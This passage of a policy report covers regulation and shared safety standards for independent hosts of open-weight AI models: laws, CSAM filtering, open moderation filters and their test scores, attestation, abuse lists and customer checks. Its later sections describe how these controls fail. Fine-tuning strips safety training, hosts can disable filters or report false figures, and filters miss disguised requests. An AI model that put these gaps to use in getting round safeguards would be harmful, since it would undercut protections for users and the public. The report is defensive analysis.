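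California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues note that few models are known to be that large, and those are closed, so the law doesn't cover most open-weight models or the people who host them.

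In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

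Approval before release would matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because it's the last chance to stop every copy. It would do little about models that people have already downloaded. A liability rule might discourage developers from publishing weights, since they could have to pay for the behaviour of systems that other people had altered. The effect would depend on whether courts held the developer or the host liable for the host's changes.

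In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The recommendation has no legal force of its own. If adopted, it would exclude hosts based on where their model came from, regardless of how they run it, so a host that served Qwen with good filters would lose federal work while a careless host that served Llama would not.

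### Hobbyists and hosts abroad

Someone who runs a model at home for a few friends has almost no duties under any of these laws. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it, free or paid, as part of a commercial activity, which a hobbyist usually isn't doing. Criminal law still applies, so a hobbyist who knowingly helps a friend commit fraud could be prosecuted, though one who doesn't know that strangers are using the machine probably couldn't be.

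Many laws cover foreign hosts but can be hard to enforce against them. The AI Act applies to companies outside Europe that offer systems there, wherever they keep their servers. A company with European customers, staff or bank accounts has good reason to comply. A small host that takes cryptocurrency and has no office in Europe might ignore a fine, and the regulator would then have to pressure others, such as a payment company or an internet provider. Cloud companies that check who rents their machines could also help regulators.

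The laws therefore affect established commercial hosts most, and these were already the most likely to have filters and logs. Regulating them can still reduce large-scale fraud and protect their users, but it won't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Would heavier duties leave only large hosts?

Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. Suppose that testing, record-keeping and legal advice cost each host $50,000 a year. A host with $1.2 million in annual revenue would spend about 4% of it on compliance, while a host with $48,000 would spend more than it takes in. This invented example shows why Williams and colleagues expect regulation to fall hardest on small companies and make markets more concentrated.

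The largest hosts would survive, and so would hobbyists and foreign hosts that the law can't reach. Small, law-abiding companies would be the most likely to close, perhaps including one that serves a neglected language or adapts a model for local clinics. Some of their customers would move to large hosts, and some would run the model themselves with fewer safeguards. Losing these companies would also reduce the variety that makes local rules useful.

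Lawmakers can limit this damage by choosing what triggers a duty. The European ban on sexual images requires safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system, so a text-only host has much less to do than an image host. The 2026 amendments also extended some of the AI Act's relief for small businesses, such as simpler paperwork, to somewhat larger ones. A duty to register every fine-tune would burden small hosts much more, and most of the registered fine-tunes would be harmless.

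## Which safety standards could independent hosts share?

Hosts could share the expensive parts of safety work, such as filters and tests, and keep their own rules for everything else. This would make it cheaper for small hosts to comply with the law. They could share a minimum list of forbidden content, open filters, a published identity for each system they serve, reports of abuse, and checks on customers. Much of the technology already exists, but a host that refuses to take part often loses nothing.

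### A common floor for plainly illegal content

Hosts are most likely to agree on a short list of minimum standards. They disagree about politics and pornography, but hardly any of them would defend child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal in most countries.

AI Horde is a network that sends users' requests for images and text to volunteers' computers. It combines a minimum standard of this kind with local rules. Its founder, who writes as dbzer0, banned CSAM from the start and filters almost nothing else across the network. In *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, dbzer0 explains that a central filter checks every prompt before it reaches a volunteer's computer, which then scans each image it makes.

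Volunteers can add stricter rules but can't opt out of the network's ban. According to dbzer0's *NSFW filter is back!*, they can refuse to make adult images, or allow them but list words that trigger a block. The default settings in horde-sdk, the project's software kit, censor hate speech, violence and self-harm. The software also records suspected CSAM separately from adult content.

The founder reports spending weeks on the filters, which new volunteers can use without repeating that work. Mistakes in the filters also affect the volunteers who use them. An early version of the image check blocked pictures of pregnant women until the founder adjusted it. Someone who rejects the ban can run a separate copy of the software, as dbzer0 told a critic, but then loses access to the network's users and computers, a penalty that unconnected hosts can't impose on each other.

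*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google's cloud service. Customers can adjust the filters for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, but not the ones for CSAM and personal data. Google runs its own CSAM check on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's filtering.

A small host outside such a service would have to install a filter itself. If users can upload pictures, the host should also check them against databases of known abuse images, as IFTAS did for small social media servers until its money ran out. Commercial hosts could pay for a shared service out of their revenue. A host that refuses could face prosecution or, in the EU, a fine under the new ban on sexual images, but only if the authorities can find and reach it.

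Hosts would find it harder to agree on when to refuse instructions for making weapons. Much of the relevant chemistry is in textbooks, and a student may ask the same question as a poisoner. A shared minimum standard could cover the most obviously harmful requests and leave the others to each host.

### Open filters that apply a host's own rules

Older filters learn a fixed set of forbidden categories from thousands of labelled examples, so a host that wants different rules has to train the filter again. The gpt-oss-safeguard filter instead takes a written policy with each text it checks and returns a verdict with its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). With the same filter, a hospital could allow questions about doses that a school blocks. The filter's weights are free to download, use and change.

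OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time when it had to apply several policies at once, and the smaller one 43.6%. The scores look low because a single mistake on any policy counts as a failure. A filter that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). A version of GPT-5 scored 43.2% on the same test.

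*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compares 33 filters and general models. The table shows its results for three open filters. The costs are converted from the paper's figures for 1,400 requests, and the Qwen results are for its strict setting.

| Filter | Rules it applies | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
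| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | The host's own | 89.0% | 0% | $79 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Built in | 94.9% | 0% | $129 one at a time, $4 in batches |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Built in | 92.7% | 0.7% | $129 one at a time, under $1 in batches |

Checking both prompts and answers with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would cost about $180 per million exchanges, and each check takes about half a second. Long policies and conversations would raise the cost. The smallest Qwen filter needs little more than a gigabyte of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so even a hobbyist could run it.

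These results are close to a best case, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests. The test included only 300 harmless requests, so a filter that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag about 1% of harmless requests in general. Disguised requests were much harder to classify, and every specialised detector of such attacks flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests that looked like attacks.

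*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a test that was harder for open filters. The researchers work at the company Reflection, and their own filter scored highest. It has 14 built-in categories and runs on one data-centre graphics card. When each filter could wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless requests, theirs caught 78.6% of harmful ones and the next best model caught 66.1%. No model caught more than about two thirds of harmful requests about chemical weapons, which wouldn't stop someone willing to keep trying.

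Even a 5% error rate produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. The Iris filter would catch about 79 of them and also flag 495 harmless ones, so 86% of its flags would be wrong. Having a person review the flagged requests would make more sense than having the host block them all automatically. Reflection designed the filter for reviewing logged conversations, and only in English.

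Filters with built-in rules also adapt poorly to someone else's policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* scored models on how well they applied Bluesky's rules to 1,000 random posts. It used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a filter misses bad posts or flags good ones. The best open general-purpose models scored 0.52, and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Llama Guard scored 0.14, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Gemma 4, one of the best open models, caught 67% of the posts that broke the rules, but 58% of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's system caught only 12%, with no false alarms. Only 27 of the posts broke the rules, so these percentages are rough.

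Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, so a policy is worth writing carefully. A host without a lawyer could use software to help draft one. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a tool that expands a short description into a full policy, and this raised one small model's average F1 from 0.75 to 0.79. Short instructions may be enough for obvious cases. In Waibl and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with a one-line instruction than with a list of categories.

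A host can save money by using two filters. OpenAI does this with the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard. A small, fast filter picks out suspicious text, and a slower one checks only that text. If a batched Qwen filter sent a tenth of requests to the slower one, checking a million requests would cost about $12 instead of $79. But the slower filter would not check anything the fast one missed. OpenAI has used up to 16% of its computing power on safety reasoning for some recent launches. Hosts with little hardware have other options, such as the filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which also accepts custom policies and is based on a model with 4 billion parameters.

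An organisation called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) collects and supports free tools of this kind. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community where users compare results. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes it as a $27 million non-profit formed by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, with plans to offer policy templates, test data and review software. According to Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, charities and universities also helped set it up.

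In its launch announcement on longform.social, ROOST calls the filter a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is an advantage over IFTAS's scanning service because a downloaded filter keeps working, though it will miss new kinds of abuse if nobody updates it. A host that refuses to use such a filter loses nothing unless a customer or regulator asks about it.

### A published identity for each served system

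A host could publish a label that identifies exactly what it is serving. The label would include a hash of the model's weights, which changes if even one parameter does. A customer could compare the host's hash with the developer's, and if they match, the two sets of weights are almost certainly identical.

A matching hash doesn't prove that a host is using the file, since the host could publish the right hash and run a cheaper model. The hash also doesn't cover the host's standing instructions, filter or settings, or show whether the model was trained well.

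A useful label would therefore cover the whole served system:

- the hash of the weights and the precision at which they run
- the serving software and its version
- a hash of the standing instructions, which the host can keep secret
- the filter and its threshold
- the date of the last change, and the safety tests that the host has run since then

Most of this is record-keeping that a small host could automate. It would also make published tests more useful. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine developers publish safety scores and six compare versions, but these results don't help a customer who can't tell which version is answering. A permanent name isn't enough, because the model behind it can change. Google, for example, tells customers that one kind of Gemini name always points to the latest stable model. This label would describe the model as the host had modified it, which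 a safety card for the developer's release would not cover.

Repeated tests can show whether a system has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes sending the same set of requests to each new version and measuring

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

where x is a request, g is the outcome (such as an answer or a refusal), and D is the share of requests whose outcome changes. Suppose a host tests 1,000 requests before and after an update. If 25 change from refusal to answer and 15 from answer to refusal, D is 4%, although the overall refusal rate falls by only one percentage point.

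A change isn't necessarily bad, so someone has to review those 40 requests. The measure also misses cases where both versions answer a request but the new version's answer is more dangerous. A model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, so the host should first test the old version twice to see how much changes by chance. *RADE* also recommends adding new requests to each test, which makes it harder for a host to prepare its system in advance.

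Tests show how a system behaved, while hardware attestation can show what was running:

1. The host loads the model and its software into a protected part of the processor.
2. The processor computes a hash of what is there and signs it with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
3. The customer's software checks the signature against the chipmaker's records, and the hash against the host's label.
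4. If the host changes anything inside the protected part, the next hash won't match.

The equipment exists, but Ansari found that none of the four large AI and cloud companies he examined offered this check to ordinary customers of their models. He thinks they could within two or three years. Phala, a small host, already advertises attestation. The hardware he cites includes Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, which few hobbyists own. A purely mathematical proof would not need trusted hardware, but it is still far too slow for large models.

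Attestation covers only what is inside the protected part, so a host could still put an undisclosed filter in front of it. Attestation also can't show that the rules are good.

Hosts would pay for labels and tests, which routers could check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests shared records of who tested a system and what risks remained, new tests after major updates, and cheap public tools in local languages. A host that won't publish a label might lose hospitals and schools as customers, but it would probably keep people who want fewer refusals.

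### Shared abuse reports and host reputation lists

A host that closes a scammer's account could warn other hosts, so that the scammer can't simply move to another one. Hosts could also keep a shared list that rates each host, based on test requests that anyone can repeat. Email operators have long shared such information, but model hosts don't seem to have an established list.

A public list of hosts that answer harmful requests would also help people who want those answers find them. It would be safer to publish the names of hosts that pass the safety tests, and report failures only to the host concerned and to the routers and cloud companies that deal with it.

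The operator of a list of model hosts could follow the email standards, publishing the criteria for listing and removing hosts for free. The operator should also attach dated evidence to each entry and give a host time to fix a problem before listing it. Entries should expire unless a new test confirms them, and someone other than the original tester should decide appeals. These rules would matter most to small hosts, which can't rely on being too important to block.

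Ansari draws two lessons from other industries. Aviation separates reports of safety problems from legal liability and has investigators independent of airlines and regulators. Hosts would probably admit more mistakes under similar rules. Banks report suspicious transactions under standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have adopted, but that system took thirty years to build and its thresholds still need regular changes.

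A small host would need a contact address and enough logs to check a report, and many hobbyists would not qualify. Routers and large commercial hosts are most likely to pay for the list because they would use it most. A host can ignore a bad rating unless its router, cloud company or customers act on it.

### Customer checks by cloud companies and routers

Large companies already collect some information about who uses their models. Ansari reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can all trace requests to an account. OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days depending on the model, and Anthropic asks for identity documents in some cases.

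Identity checks work best together with limits on use. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute, which is enough for 72,000 scam messages a day. A gang that wanted to send a million a day would need 14 such accounts, and 14 real or stolen identities if each account required proof of identity. At a higher tier, with 4,000 requests a minute, one account would be enough. It therefore makes sense for hosts to start with light checks and require much more proof of identity from customers who want a lot of capacity.

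No single company may know both who is using an open-weight model and what they ask it. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine knows who pays for it but not what users ask the model. A routing service can see the requests, but its customer may be an app with thousands of users. The NCSC found that some customers resell access illegally, so the verified name on an account may not be that of the person using it.

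A small host could leave customer checks to its router and avoid storing copies of passports, which would be expensive to protect. The router would pay for the checks and probably pass on the cost. A host or customer that refuses could lose its account, but a competing router might accept it without any checks. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government should require cloud companies to check customers who use large amounts of computing power for AI. Such a rule would limit this competition within the US.

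### What Ansari's assessment found

Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI systems while people are using them, including most of those above. Fifteen had a commercial foundation that at least one large company was already using. Two more could be ready in two or three years, two needed five to ten years of research, and one was speculative. These ratings describe the available technology. Some of the foundations are weak. For example, companies publish safety evaluations, but customers can't verify the results.

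The picture is worse if someone is trying to defeat the controls. Ansari considered opponents with different amounts of skill and money, up to the level of a state. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms he rated as adequate against each:

| Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| The host itself | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A host can defeat many of the controls because it operates them. It can switch off its own filter or report false figures. Only two mechanisms, attestation and digital signatures on a model's actions, remain adequate against a moderately capable host, and both rely on cryptography.

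Fine-tuning creates another weakness, since someone who can change a model's weights can remove its safety training. Filters, usage limits and account bans are outside the model and can still work afterward, but only if someone else controls them. If a customer runs a fine-tuned model on a cloud company's service, the company's filter still works. A host that runs its own fine-tuned model on its own machine also controls the filter, so it can remove all the protections.

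The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, but nobody rechecked the ratings in the table. The evidence comes from four very large companies, so it probably overstates what small hosts could do today.

### Privacy, censorship and capture

Shared checks could expose what people ask in private, such as things a patient hasn't told their family. Ansari says that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting. Hosts can reduce the risk by running filters on their own machines, deleting harmless conversations quickly and sharing only confirmed abuse. But a host that keeps nothing can't investigate a complaint, so some loss of privacy is hard to avoid. The loss is easier to justify for a customer who sends a million requests a day than for someone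 who asks ten questions.

A shared minimum standard could also grow into censorship. Once every host has the same filter, a government or a nervous company could add political subjects to it. One of dbzer0's critics argued similarly that a single ban would lead to others. The founder replied that volunteers would face serious legal risks if such images were on their machines, and that anyone could run an uncensored version of the software. This is a good defence of AI Horde because people can leave it, but it is weaker for a standard that every router and cloud company enforces. Hosts could protect themselves by keeping the list short, publishing every change and requiring wide agreement before adding anything. They should also check what a filter blocks before they install it, since some filters, such as Qwen3Guard, flag politically sensitive topics.

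The third worry is that large firms will write the standards to suit themselves. OpenAI and Google helped to found ROOST, and they can afford tests and paperwork that would ruin a small rival. Free weights partly address this, because anyone can change or replace a filter. Independent tests also help. BELLS-O was written by people who don't sell filters, and it had a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute. Small hosts could have seats on the body that sets the rules, and lighter duties below a certain volume of traffic. Replacing the large firms' money would be hard, though. Casper and colleagues note that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, and IFTAS shows how little small donors may contribute.

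### Which standards could enforce themselves?

A standard enforces itself if a host that ignores it loses something it needs. Email, the fediverse and app stores each have a gate that operators or developers want to get through:

| | Gate | Enforcer | Who pays | Burden on small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The recipient's server accepts the message | Mail operators, above all Google and other large ones | Mail operators, and senders who must comply | Moderate: technical setup, and trouble if a list is wrong |
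| Fediverse | Other servers exchange posts | Each server's administrator | Mostly volunteers and donors | High: constant moderation with little money |
| App stores | The store lists the app | Apple and Google | The stores, from their share of sales | Moderate: review, and the risk of losing an account |
| Model hosting | None for a private copy; a router, cloud account or contract for some hosts | Routers, cloud companies, large customers and courts | Mostly hosts | Low for a small filter, high for attestation and legal paperwork |

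Of the standards hosts could share, a published identity needs the least outside enforcement, because a customer such as a hospital can refuse to buy from a host that won't provide one. Routers could display it next to the price, so a missing one would be obvious. This would make it harder for a careless host to pass as a careful one, though it wouldn't make permissive hosts stricter.

Customer checks can work if the main routers and cloud companies all require them. A company that requires them alone may lose business to the others, so these checks probably need a law or a joint agreement. Likewise, reputation lists matter only if companies that can withhold business or services consult them.

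Hosts can choose not to use open filters, but the filters could still spread if serving software such as Ollama included a small one, switched on by default.

The common minimum standard depends most on outside enforcement, since the hosts that break it are the least likely to sign up. Ansari's comparison of who could enforce the 20 mechanisms supports this. He rated ten as central tools for cloud platforms and marketplaces and seven for national regulators, but only one for voluntary industry schemes. By his definition, such schemes have no independent certifying body, so an agreement with outside auditors might work better.

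Routers could reasonably start with a label that identifies the system each host runs. Hosts can provide it with little effort, and test results, abuse reports and ratings are more useful when everyone knows which system they describe.
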